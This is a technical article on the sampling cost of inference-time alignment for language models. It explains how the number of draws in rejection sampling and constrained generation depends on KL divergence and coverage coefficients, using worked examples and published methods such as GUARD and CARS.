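# The sampling cost of inference-time alignment and its dependence on KL divergence from the base model

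## The target distribution, the distance to it and what counts as cost

Inference-time alignment steers a language model's output without retraining the model. A language model takes a text, the prompt, and produces a continuation, the response, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters to make better responses more probable. Inference-time methods leave the parameters unchanged and do extra computation for each prompt. They draw a number of responses, score them, and use the scores to decide what to return. Best-of-n, for instance, draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score. The amount of computation needed depends on how far the desired behaviour is from the model's unaided behaviour. For methods that work only with complete responses, the number of draws grows roughly exponentially with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,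 which is one measure of that distance.

The base model, written π_ref, supplies the draws. At each position it gives a probability to every possible next token, and the product of the probabilities of the tokens in a response y is π_ref(y), the probability of the whole response. A reward function r assigns each response a number. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives agreement with human preferences, a proof checker's verdict and unit test results as examples of true reward, and distinguishes true reward from the reward model, the imperfect stand-in that a sampler has to use in practice. The definitions below are for a single prompt and apply whether r is the true reward or the reward model.

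### The exponentially tilted distribution

Maximising reward alone has a drawback even when the reward is perfect. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, the optimum then puts all its probability on the single best-scoring response, or on the few that tie for first place, and the variety of the base model disappears. The usual remedy is to charge for departures from the base model and look for the distribution π that maximises

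E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

Here E_π is the average over responses drawn from π, KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the same responses, and β > 0 sets how strongly divergence from π_ref is penalized. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) write in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that a small KL divergence is desirable because it implies that the capabilities of the base model largely survive.

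This problem has an exact solution, the exponentially tilted distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = E_ref[exp(r(y)/β)].

The normalising constant Z, an average over the base model's responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. To see that π* is optimal, take any distribution π and substitute the formula into log(π/π*), which becomes log(π/π_ref) − r/β + log Z. Averaging over responses from π and multiplying by β gives

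E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The term β·log Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the right-hand side is largest at π = π*. The identity also shows that a sampler whose output follows π falls short of the best attainable objective by exactly β·KL(π‖π*). *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses this to turn a question about reward into one about sampling.

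With a large β the target stays near the base model; as β shrinks towards zero it concentrates on the highest-scoring responses. Instead of fixing the price, one can fix a KL budget and maximise reward within it. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, note that the two formulations are equivalent, and that sweeping the price traces out the highest reward available at every budget. (Some authors, among them Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, write β for the inverse of the β used here, so that a large value means strong steering.)

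Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. For the question of cost, this reading is useful because it separates choosing a target distribution from reaching it. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty trains a new model to approximate π*, while rejection sampling and related methods use the base model to draw from π* or something close to it. Both can aim at the same distribution and differ only in the cost of reaching it. The target can also come from a yes-or-no requirement instead of a graded reward. Replacing exp(r/β) with 1 for acceptable responses and 0 for the rest gives the base model conditioned on acceptability, and Z is then the probability that a response from the base model satisfies the requirement.

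### Measuring the distance

Every measure used here derives from the likelihood ratio w(y) = π*(y)/π_ref(y), the factor by which the target raises or lowers the probability of a response. For the tilted distribution w(y) = exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Averaged over the base model's own responses, w is always 1. Four summaries of it matter:

- the KL divergence, KL(π*‖π_ref) = E_*[log w], where E_* is the average over responses from the target;
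- the χ² divergence, E_ref[(w − 1)²];
- the average coverage coefficient, C = E_*[w];
- the maximum coverage coefficient, C∞, the largest value of w on any response.

The χ² divergence and C carry the same information. Expanding the square gives E_ref[w²] − 2·E_ref[w] + 1, and since E_ref[w²] = E_*[w] and E_ref[w] = 1, the total is C − 1. (Huang and colleagues put a factor of one half in front of their χ², so their value is half of this one.)

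The summaries always come in the same order:

KL(π*‖π_ref) ≤ log C ≤ log C∞.

The left inequality follows from Jensen's inequality. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of log w cannot exceed the logarithm of the average of w. The right inequality holds because an average cannot exceed a maximum. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, place all three quantities in the family of Rényi divergences, which never decrease as a parameter called the order rises. KL has order 1, log C has order 2 and log C∞ has order infinity. The three are equal when w takes a single value on every response that the target can produce. This is the case for a yes-or-no requirement, where each equals −log Z.

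A toy example shows how far apart they can otherwise be. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: a curt answer, a full answer, and a full answer with a check of its working, with rewards 0, 1 and 2. Let β = 1/log 10 ≈ 0.434, so each extra point of reward multiplies the weight by ten. Then Z = 0.9 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 2.8.

| Response | π_ref | Reward | exp(r/β) | π* | w | log w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
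| Curt | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0.321 | 0.357 | −1.030 |
| Full | 0.09 | 1 | 10 | 0.321 | 3.571 | 1.273 |
| Checked | 0.01 | 2 | 100 | 0.357 | 35.714 | 3.576 |

Averaging the last column under π* gives a KL divergence of 1.36. Averaging w under π* gives C = 14.0, so the χ² divergence is 13.0 and log C is 2.64. The largest ratio is C∞ = 35.7, with logarithm 3.58. On the scale of draws, the three measures are 3.9, 14.0 and 35.7, a ninefold spread in a problem with only three possible responses. As expected, the tilted distribution scores highest on the objective, at 0.447. The base model scores 0.11, and always giving the checked answer scores exactly 0 because the KL penalty cancels its two points of reward.

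If rewards lie between 0 and some R_max, then Z is at least 1 and w is at most exp(R_max/β). This bound is loose because it doesn't depend on the base model. In the example it is 100, nearly three times the true maximum.

Most of the gap between KL and C comes from rare responses with enormous ratios. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), a study of rare-event simulation, notes that averaging the logarithm of the weights "dampens the influence of rare, large weights", whereas the χ² divergence involves second moments, which these weights can dominate. Suppose that a target gives probability 0.001 to a response that the base model produces once in a billion draws. Its ratio is a million, so it adds 0.014 to the KL divergence and 1,000 to C. A sampler can ignore this response if it is allowed to miss a thousandth of the target's probability, but not if it must reproduce the target exactly.

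### Nats, and which way round

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. One nat corresponds to a factor of e ≈ 2.72 in probability, and one bit, which is log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, corresponds to a factor of 2. A target that always returns the same response, which the base model produces with probability 0.01, has a KL divergence of log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats from the base model.

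KL divergence is not symmetric. KL(π*‖π_ref) averages log w over responses from the target, and grows when the target puts more probability on responses the base model rarely produces. KL(π_ref‖π*) averages −log w over responses from the base model, and grows when the target puts less probability on responses the base model often produces. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gain in expected reward from the base model to the tilted distribution is exactly β times the sum of the two divergences. In the three-response example, where β = 0.434, the divergences are 1.355 and 0.776 nats. Expected reward rises from 0.110 to 1.036, and this gain of 0.926 equals 0.434 × (1.355 + 0.776) up to rounding.

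The relevant direction of KL divergence for sampling cost is KL(π*‖π_ref). The earlier target that always returns the checked answer gives zero probability to responses that make up 99% of the base model's output, so KL(π_ref‖π*) is infinite. Yet finding the checked answer takes only a hundred draws on average, because unwanted responses can be discarded and the number of draws depends on how rare the wanted ones are. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) showed in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, when averages under one distribution are estimated from draws of another, the necessary and sufficient number of draws is about the exponential of this same KL divergence, under a condition on how much log w fluctuates. If the target includes responses that the base model can never produce, KL(π*‖π_ref) is infinite and no number of draws will reproduce the target.

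### How KL adds up along a response

The probability of a response is a product over tokens, so log w is a sum over tokens, and its average is too. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) gives the resulting rule: the KL divergence between two models over whole responses is the expected sum of the divergences between their next-token distributions. For a response of H tokens,

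KL(π*‖π_ref) = E_* [ Σ_h KL(π*(·|y_<h) ‖ π_ref(·|y_<h)) ],

where h runs from 1 to H and y_<h stands for the tokens before position h.

Small shifts therefore add up over a response. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token response is 10 nats from the base model, and e^10 is about 22,000. At 400 tokens the distance is 20 nats, and e^20 is about 485 million. A shift of 0.05 nats is modest, roughly enough to turn an even choice between two tokens into a 66-to-34 one. The 10 nats can also come from a few tokens. A target that agrees with the base model everywhere except at ten positions, where it always picks a token of base probability 0.37, is also about 10 nats away.

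The coverage coefficients also grow with length, and faster. Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate this with coin tosses. If the base model tosses fair coins and the target tosses coins that land heads 90% of the time, their formulas give a KL divergence of 0.368 nats per toss and a log C of 0.495. Log C∞ is log(0.9/0.5), or 0.588. Over 100 tosses the totals are 36.8, 49.5 and 58.8, so the small gap per toss makes C about 300,000 times as large as the exponential of the KL divergence. Rohatgi and colleagues note that C∞ for a response of H tokens can reach 2^H even if no token's probability more than doubles.

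Nobody can compute the KL divergence between two large language models exactly, because the sum runs over every possible string. The ordinary estimate draws responses from the target and averages log w. Since log w is negative for some responses, a small sample can give a negative estimate, even though the true divergence is never negative. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) replaces log w for each sampled response with a sum of next-token divergences, each computed exactly over the vocabulary. This keeps the estimate unbiased and never increases its variance.

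That estimate requires draws from the target, which a sampler does not have at first. Phan and colleagues study an estimate that needs only n draws from the base model and their rewards. It equals log n minus the entropy of the weights exp(r/β), normalized to sum to 1. On average it exceeds the true divergence by less than log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. It can never exceed log n, so a thousand draws cannot give an estimate above 6.9 nats, and an estimate of 10 nats takes at least 22,000 draws. The number of base-model draws needed to measure a large divergence therefore grows exponentially with the divergence, as does the number needed to sample from the target.

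Published KL figures are often averages over many prompts, which understate the average sampling cost because cost grows exponentially with KL. If half the prompts need 5 nats and half need 15, the mean is 10 nats, and e^10 is about 22,000, but the mean of the exponentials is about 1.6 million.

### Access to the model, and units of cost

How much computation a sampler needs depends on its access to the model. The most restricted access provides only complete responses and their rewards, which is enough for best-of-n. It is also enough to weight responses towards the tilted distribution, because exp(r/β) gives w up to the unknown constant Z.

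In the sample-and-evaluate framework of Huang and colleagues, the algorithm also learns the probability of each sampled response under the base model. The weights of a reward-tilted target do not depend on these probabilities, but those of some other targets do. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which the target was the same language model under a different prompt, so w is a ratio of two model probabilities, which no reward function supplies. Allowing access to log-probabilities also strengthens negative results, because a lower bound proved for algorithms that know them also applies to algorithms that do not.

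Access to partial responses changes the problem more. In the setting of Rohatgi and colleagues, an algorithm can stop after any number of tokens, sample the next token, look up its probability, and obtain a score for the unfinished text. The ideal score is the value function, which is the expected final weight if the base model completes the response. An algorithm with good scores can drop an unpromising 200-token response after ten tokens, without generating the other 190. A lower bound on the number of complete responses does not apply to such an algorithm.

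Sampling cost can be measured in several units. For methods that draw complete responses, the natural unit is the number of responses, n. Generating them takes about n·H tokens, where H is the response length in tokens, so 22,000 responses of 200 tokens come to 4.4 million tokens. Reward evaluations need a separate count. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) distinguish queries to the model from queries to the reward, because a reward can require human labels, heavy code execution or formal verification, and because an algorithm may generate many responses but have only a few judged.

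Golowich and colleagues count evaluations of a process reward model, a learned scorer of partial responses. Counting evaluations instead of tokens can change how methods compare. Best-of-32 with 200-token responses generates 6,400 tokens and makes 32 reward evaluations. A method that extends 32 partial responses in parallel and scores each after every token also generates 6,400 tokens, but makes 6,400 evaluations. Scoring only after every 20 tokens reduces this to 320. If each evaluation requires a pass through a second large model, these methods use different amounts of compute even though they generate the same number of tokens.

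## Exact rejection sampling and its acceptance rate

Rejection sampling turns draws from the base model into draws from the target, with no error in the output distribution. John von Neumann described the method in 1951. It needs complete responses, their likelihood ratios and a constant M that is at least C∞, the largest ratio. The sampler repeats three steps:

1. Draw a response y from the base model.
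2. Draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. Return y if u ≤ w(y)/M. Otherwise discard y and go back to the first step.

The third step keeps y with probability w(y)/M, which never exceeds 1 because M ≥ C∞. Rohatgi and colleagues call the method outcome-level rejection sampling because it accepts or rejects only complete responses.

### Why the output follows the target

On any one pass, the probability of drawing y and then accepting it is

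π_ref(y) · w(y)/M = π*(y)/M.

Summing π*(y)/M over all responses gives the acceptance rate, 1/M, because the target probabilities sum to one. Dividing π*(y)/M by this rate gives π*(y), the probability that an accepted response is y, so the accepted draws follow the target exactly. An M larger than C∞ wastes draws but leaves the output distribution unchanged.

Each draw is accepted independently with the same probability, so the number of draws needed has a geometric distribution with mean M (*Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding*, 2025). Half of all runs finish within about 0.69·M draws, and one in a hundred takes more than 4.6·M. A user who prefers a fixed batch can generate n responses in parallel and return any accepted one. Block and Polyanskiy (2023) show in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* that n = M·log(1/δ) draws are enough to keep the chance that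 none is accepted below δ.

Since log C∞ is never smaller than the KL divergence, M ≥ C∞ ≥ e^KL, and so

acceptance rate = 1/M ≤ e^(−KL).

A target 10 nats from the base model needs at least 22,000 draws per accepted response, however well one chooses M. With M = C∞, the bound is exact for a yes-or-no constraint, as *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) shows. For other targets the shortfall has a simple form. Writing log M as log w(y) + log(M/w(y)) and averaging over the target gives

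log M = KL(π*‖π_ref) + E_*[log(M/w)].

The last term is the average negative log acceptance probability of responses sampled from the target. It is zero only if the sampler always accepts every response the target can produce.

A better acceptance rule cannot remove this term. Goc and Flamich (2024), in *On Channel Simulation with Causal Rejection Samplers*, consider every exact sampler that examines draws in order and decides when to stop based on the draws so far. Let K be the number of draws it examines. Whether it reaches the k-th draw depends only on earlier draws, so the expected number of times a response y appears among the examined draws is E[K]·π_ref(y). The probability of returning y cannot exceed this number, so π*(y) ≤ E[K]·π_ref(y), or E[K] ≥ w(y). This holds for every response, so E[K] is at least the largest ratio, C∞. Von Neumann's rule with M = C∞ achieves this minimum.

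Goc and Flamich's result and a later one on the same sampler come from data compression. A sender and a receiver share a list of random draws, and the sender transmits only the position of the draw to keep. The obvious code for that position takes about log₂ M bits. Hill, Alajaji and colleagues (2026), in *Rejection Sampling is Optimal for Relative Entropy Coding*, construct a shorter code that takes at most I + log₂(I + 1) + 2.45 bits, where I is the KL divergence in bits, averaged over the targets the sender might have. With an average of 10 nats, or 14.4 bits, the message needs at most about 21 bits, however large M is. KL divergence thus comes close to measuring the information needed to identify the accepted draw, but the sender still examines M draws on average to find it, and M depends on the largest ratio.

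### What a tilted target costs

For the exponentially tilted distribution, the smallest valid constant is M = exp(R_max/β)/Z, where R_max is the highest reward that any response earns. The unknown Z then cancels from the acceptance probability:

w(y)/M = exp(−(R_max − r(y))/β).

The sampler always accepts a response with the maximum reward, and the acceptance probability falls by a factor of e for each β by which a response's reward is below that maximum. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) use this rule to collect responses for training a language model.

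The logarithm of the expected number of draws is R_max/β − log Z. Averaging log w over the target gives KL = E_*[r]/β − log Z. Subtracting one from the other leaves

log(expected draws) = KL(π*‖π_ref) + (R_max − E_*[r])/β.

The second term accounts for the extra sampling needed when some of the target's responses earn less than R_max. The sampler has to accept these responses in the right proportion to the best ones. It can accept the best ones with probability at most 1, so it can only get the proportion right by rejecting most of the others.

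The three-response example shows how this works. With β = 0.434, the sampler always accepts the checked answer, accepts the full answer one time in ten and the curt answer one time in a hundred. A thousand draws contain on average 10 checked, 90 full and 900 curt answers, of which it keeps 10, 9 and 9. Those 28 responses have the target's proportions, at a cost of 35.7 draws each. In logarithms, the cost of 3.58 nats consists of 1.36 nats of KL divergence and 2.22 nats for unclaimed reward. (Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a χ² penalty, which gives a target whose ratios rise less steeply with reward and which is therefore cheaper to sample.)

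### A reward that the base model rarely earns

Suppose a response earns reward 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails, and the base model passes with probability 0.001. Then Z = 0.999 + 0.001·exp(1/β), and the other quantities follow from the formulas above.

| β | Pass rate under π* | KL (nats) | Unclaimed reward term | Expected draws | e^KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
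| 0.2 | 0.129 | 0.509 | 4.353 | 129 | 1.7 |
| 1/log 999 ≈ 0.145 | 0.500 | 2.761 | 3.453 | 500 | 15.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.957 | 6.430 | 0.434 | 957 | 620 |
| 0.05 | >0.999 | 6.908 | 0.000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Limit as β → 0 | 1 | 6.908 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

At β = 0.2 the KL divergence is only half a nat, so the bound implies only that the sampler needs at least 1.7 draws on average, but it actually needs 129. Failures make up 87% of the target distribution and 99.9% of the base model's outputs, yet the sampler accepts each failure with probability only e^(−5), or 0.7%. Out of 1,000 draws, it keeps on average the single pass and about 6.7 of the 999 failures.

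Von Neumann's method keeps every pass in this example, so the expected number of draws per accepted response is the target's pass rate divided by the base model's, or 0.129/0.001 = 129. Another method is to toss a biased coin first, then draw until a response passes with probability 0.129, and otherwise draw until one fails. This takes about 130 draws on average, slightly more than von Neumann's method. Goc and Flamich's bound implies that it could not take fewer.

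As β shrinks, the unclaimed term disappears and the cost levels off at 1,000 draws. *Q-Probe* (Li, Jelassi and colleagues, 2024) gives the expected number of iterations as M, for any M at least as large as every exp(r/β), and infers that M must go to infinity as β goes to zero. This leaves out the normalising constant Z. The expected number of draws is M divided by Z, and Z also grows as β shrinks. At β = 0.05, exp(1/β) is 485 million, but the sampler needs 1,000 draws. In general, the limit is one over the base model's probability of producing a response with the top reward. That limit is finite, though for a proof of a hard theorem it could still be too large to be feasible.

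*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the acceptance rate as exp(−gap/β), where the gap is the difference between the best reward and the average one. A gap of 1 at β = 0.1 then gives an acceptance rate of about 0.00004, or 22,000 draws per accepted response. This figure needs similar caution, because the formula is right if "average" means β·log Z, which weights high rewards heavily. Using the ordinary mean gives only an upper limit on the number of draws. In the example above, the mean reward is 0.001, so the gap from the mean is 0.999 and the formula predicts about 21,800 draws at β = 0.1. The correct average is 0.314, which gives a gap of 0.686 and the 957 draws in the table.

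Xiong and colleagues propose raising the acceptance rate by lowering β in stages. With a gap of 1 and a final β of 0.1, they would use eleven stages, each with an acceptance rate above one third. This reduces the total computation only if draws from every intermediate distribution take little compute to produce. If each stage draws only from the samples accepted at the previous one, the overall acceptance rate is still 0.00004. Xiong and colleagues use the stages in a training procedure, where a model tuned at one stage can supply draws for the next, which moves some of the computation from sampling to training. In their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, the staged version reached an average score of 2.59 from a separate reward model, compared with 2.25 for training on a single round of rejection sampling.

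### When M is unknown, too low or infinite

The sampler does not need the value of Z, because Z cancels, but it does need the maximum reward. This maximum is known for a unit test or a proof checker, because no output can score above a pass. If the reward model is learned, the user has to assume or estimate the maximum.

If the assumed ceiling exceeds the true maximum reward by Δ, the samples are still exact, but the expected number of draws grows by a factor of exp(Δ/β). On a ten-point scale where the best response to the prompt scores 8, using 10 as the ceiling at β = 0.5 multiplies this number by e^4, or about 55. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) apply the same acceptance rule at every step of generation in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*. If they know only that the reward lies between −B₀ and B₀, the best guarantee they can give is e^(2B₀/β) proposals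 per step, which is squared when β is halved.

Liu and colleagues instead estimate the ceiling, R_max, as the highest reward among 64 responses drawn from the base model. They then go through the batch, accepting responses by the usual rule, removing the accepted ones and recalculating the maximum until they have 8. Recalculating guarantees that each round accepts at least one response. They prove that the output follows the target as the number of candidates goes to infinity, but 64 can be far too few. In the example where the base model passes with probability 0.001, 94% of batches of 64 contain no pass. Every response in such a batch has reward 0, which equals the batch maximum, so the sampler accepts every response it considers. The result is ordinary output from the base model, and the failure can't be detected from the acceptance rate, which is 100%.

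That failure is an extreme case of setting M below C∞. The ratio w/M then exceeds 1 for some responses. Acceptance probabilities are capped at 1, so the sampler accepts each response with probability min(1, w/M). The accepted responses follow a distribution proportional to π_ref(y)·min(w(y), M), which gives too little probability to the responses the target favours most. If the user in the three-response example takes the ceiling to be 1 instead of 2, the sampler always accepts full and checked answers and accepts curt ones one time in ten. The average number of draws falls from 35.7 to 5.3, but the share of checked answers drops from 36% to 5%, and the total variation distance from the target is 0.30.

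If the responses above the cap carry little of the target's probability, capping can save many samples with little loss of accuracy, and approximate samplers are designed to use this. Madhow and colleagues learn a cap that varies with the partially generated output. On a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, their method improved reward about as much as rejection sampling did, while making 12.5 times fewer queries to the base model.

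Sometimes no finite M exists. Suppose that rewards of base-model responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Then Z = exp(σ²/(2β²)), the target's rewards are normal with mean σ²/β and the same standard deviation, and

w(y) = exp(r(y)/β − σ²/(2β²)).

The KL divergence is σ²/(2β²). With σ = 1 and β = 0.5 it is only 2 nats, and e² is 7.4. But w grows without limit as the reward rises, so C∞ is infinite and von Neumann's method cannot be used. By Goc and Flamich's argument, any other exact sampler that examines draws in order needs infinitely many on average. Block and Polyanskiy, who give Gaussian noise as a natural source of unbounded ratios, therefore ask only for approximate samples. Approximation loses very little accuracy here, because responses with ratios above 1,000 make up only 0.7% of the target.

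A real language model with a length limit has finitely many responses, so its largest ratio is finite as long as the rewards are. A user may still face something like the Gaussian case. If rewards look normal as far as anyone has sampled, and the best response has a one-in-a-billion probability and a reward six standard deviations above the mean, then w for that response is e^10. Exact sampling would take at least 22,000 draws, nearly all of them needed only to get the frequency of extremely rare responses right.

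### Other uses of the name

Much of the literature on language models uses "rejection sampling" for a different procedure. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) treats the term as a synonym for best-of-n. Liu and colleagues trace this usage to earlier papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback, including those on Anthropic's assistant and Meta's Llama 2, where the term means generating a batch of responses and keeping the top one or the top few. Li and colleagues call their method "a sort of rejection sampling", although it draws a fixed number k of responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β).

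Von Neumann's method has a fixed output distribution and a variable number of draws, whereas best-of-n always returns a sample after n draws and has an output distribution that changes with n. In papers, "rejection sampling with 64 samples" usually means best-of-64, so neither the acceptance rate 1/M nor the bound e^(−KL) applies. Liu and colleagues present the top-of-the-batch procedure as the β → 0 case of their algorithm, which is correct because they take the ceiling from the batch. With the true ceiling, the sampler in this limit keeps drawing until it finds a sample that reaches the ceiling. For the test that the base model passes once in a thousand attempts, this takes 1,000 draws on average, whereas best-of-64 stops at 64 and returns a failure 94% of the time.

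## Hard constraints that the base model seldom satisfies

Many requirements have no degrees: a program must compile, a JSON object must match its schema, a summary must not reveal a name. The target is then the base model conditioned on the requirement. All allowed responses have the same likelihood ratio, w = 1/Z, where Z is the base model's probability of satisfying the constraint, so the average of log w is simply

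KL(π*‖π_ref) = −log Z,

and the acceptance rate is exactly Z = e^(−KL), or one accepted response per 1/Z draws on average. The last column of the table assumes responses of 200 tokens.

| Z | KL (nats) | Expected draws | Expected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−1 | 2.30 | 10 | 2,000 |
| 10^−2 | 4.61 | 100 | 20,000 |
| 10^−3 | 6.91 | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| 10^−4 | 9.21 | 10,000 | 2 million |
| 10^−5 | 11.51 | 100,000 | 20 million |
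| 10^−6 | 13.82 | 1 million | 200 million |
| 10^−7 | 16.12 | 10 million | 2 billion |
| 10^−8 | 18.42 | 100 million | 20 billion |
| 10^−9 | 20.72 | 1 billion | 200 billion |

Very small values of Z can come from ordinary mistakes. If the base model puts 5% of its probability on an invalid token at every position, a 100-token response is valid with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.006. At 400 tokens the probability is about one in 800 million.

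### The closest distribution that always complies

Many distributions satisfy a constraint every time. One of them returns the same valid response to every request. Conditioning gives the one closest to the base model. To see why, take any distribution p that produces only allowed responses. For each of these responses,

log(p/π_ref) = log(p/π*) + log(π*/π_ref),

and the last term is always −log Z. Averaging over responses from p gives

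KL(p‖π_ref) = KL(p‖π*) + KL(π*‖π_ref).

This is the Pythagorean identity for KL divergence, with KL in place of squared length. π* is the projection of the base model onto the set of distributions that always comply. Since KL(p‖π*) is zero only when p = π*, every other compliant p is farther from the base model. Suppose Z is 0.001 and a sampler always returns the same valid response, which has a one-in-a-million probability under the base model. The sampler's KL divergence from the base model is 13.8 nats. The constraint accounts for 6.9 nats, and excluding all the other valid responses accounts for the remaining 6.9.

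Conditioning also preserves the odds between allowed responses. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* gives the example of two sentences about where potatoes were first cultivated, one naming South America and the other Africa. If the first is 100 times as likely as the second under the base model and both satisfy the constraint, the first is still 100 times as likely under π*.

### Training a proposal, then rejecting

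Fine-tuning can raise the probability of compliance, but violations remain possible because it never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. Also, unless P = NP, some efficiently computable base models and constraints have a π* that no efficiently computable token-by-token model can match. The proof uses texts that contain a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, with a constraint that the solution be correct. A model that matched π* would give a puzzle positive probability exactly when it had a solution, so it could quickly decide whether a puzzle is solvable, a problem believed to have no fast algorithm.

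GUARD, the method proposed in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, therefore combines training with rejection. It first trains or prompts a model q, the proposal, to come close to π*. It then draws from q until a response satisfies the constraint. The output follows q*, which is q conditioned on the constraint. (The paper writes a′ for q, g′ for q* and g for π*.) If A is the probability that a draw from q passes, the formula at the start of this section, with q in place of the base model, gives

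KL(q*‖q) = −log A.

The Pythagorean identity, with q as the starting point and π* as the complying distribution, then gives

KL(π*‖q) = KL(π*‖q*) − log A.

The KL divergence between the target and the proposal is the sum of the error in the output, KL(π*‖q*), and the logarithm of the expected number of draws. Training that reduces this sum lowers the upper bound on both terms. When the base model is the proposal, the error is zero, so the divergence equals the logarithm of the expected number of draws. A different proposal can reduce the number of draws, but the output then usually no longer follows the target distribution exactly.

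In one of the paper's experiments, Gemma-2B, a small Google model, has to generate 30-token texts that contain the string "amazing". The base model does this about once in 435 draws, so Z = 0.0023 and the target distribution π* is 6.07 nats from the base model. A crude shortcut is to generate normally and force the word in at the last token if it has not yet appeared. Every text then passes without repeated sampling, but the measured KL divergence from π* to this sampler's output is 6.06 nats, almost the same as for the base model. The divergence stays this high because, if the word appears before the end, the shortcut gives the text the same probability as the base model does, which is 435 times too low.

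Prompting the model to use the word also raises the acceptance rate without training, but the word then clusters near the beginning, and the texts resemble one another more than texts from π* do. The paper's preferred method uses the prompt only to start the training. It fine-tunes on prompted texts that pass, then repeatedly draws from the current proposal and raises the probability of passing responses in proportion to π*(y)/q(y). As the proposal improves, more draws pass and provide training signal. Ordinary fine-tuning on passing responses from the base model gets one example per 435 draws, and it stalled earlier.

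With a budget of 800,000 training samples, GUARD raised the acceptance rate from 0.0023 to 0.416, almost 180-fold. The remaining error was 0.633 nats, which is far below the shortcut's 6.06 but not negligible. At that error, a typical response from π* (by geometric mean) gets only about 53% of its proper probability. Each accepted text takes 2.4 draws instead of 435, so GUARD uses fewer samples in total, including those for training, after roughly 1,850 accepted texts. This comparison excludes the compute for parameter updates.

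The other experiment uses a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on short stories. Given a gloomy two-sentence opening, the model has to produce a story whose last sentence scores above 0.98 on a classifier for joy. Training raised the acceptance rate from 0.005 to 0.306, about 60-fold.

More rejection can reduce the remaining error. Quasi-rejection sampling applies the capped acceptance rule from the previous section to draws from q. The researchers tested it on a deliberately poor proposal with an error of about 2 nats. They compared outputs only by where "amazing" appeared, which gives a lower bound on the error. Halving this measure took 1.36 times as many draws, and cutting it to a tenth took almost ten times as many. For the same reductions, a Markov chain method, which repeatedly proposes replacements for an accepted text, needed 10 and 50 times as many.

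### Remembering prefixes that cannot succeed

A sampler can use fewer draws without training if a checker can detect when a partial response can no longer satisfy the constraint. For example, a parser for sums of digits can reject "0++" because no continuation would make it a valid expression.

Such a checker is usually used for token masking. At each position, the sampler removes the tokens that would make the constraint impossible to satisfy, then draws from the rest. This changes the distribution. Suppose the base model starts 90% of its responses with A and 10% with B, and that responses satisfy the constraint 1% of the time after A and 50% of the time after B. Under π*, only 15% of responses start with A. Masking leaves the share at 90%, because both A and B have valid completions. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*,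 point out that masking may also fail to produce a valid response within the token limit, since a model writing JSON can keep opening braces without closing them. For constraints that a finite automaton can express, they instead mask every token that leaves no valid completion within the limit. This guarantees a valid response, but correcting the probabilities still requires a particle method.

Drawing the first token correctly requires the completion probabilities, which are 1% and 50% in the example. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves that computing such probabilities exactly can be as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, even when the only constraint is that the text end at a given length. Learned value functions approximate these probabilities.

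Constrained adaptive rejection sampling (CARS), which Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, gives exact samples without these probabilities. It keeps a list of invalid prefixes, initially empty, and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a complete response from the base model conditioned on avoiding every prefix on the list.
2. At each position in the response, find all the next tokens that would have made the constraint impossible to satisfy, and add the resulting prefixes to the list.
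3. Return the response if it satisfies the constraint. In either case, go back to the first step.

A tree of prefixes stores how much probability remains after each prefix once the listed invalid responses are removed, so the sampler can draw token by token. Let s be the base model's total probability of avoiding the list. Pruning raises the probability of every valid response y from π_ref(y) to π_ref(y)/s. The factor is the same for all valid responses, so the accepted ones follow π* exactly, and the error in GUARD's identity stays at zero. The acceptance rate is Z/s, which rises from Z towards 1 as the list grows, so each accepted response takes fewer draws on average.

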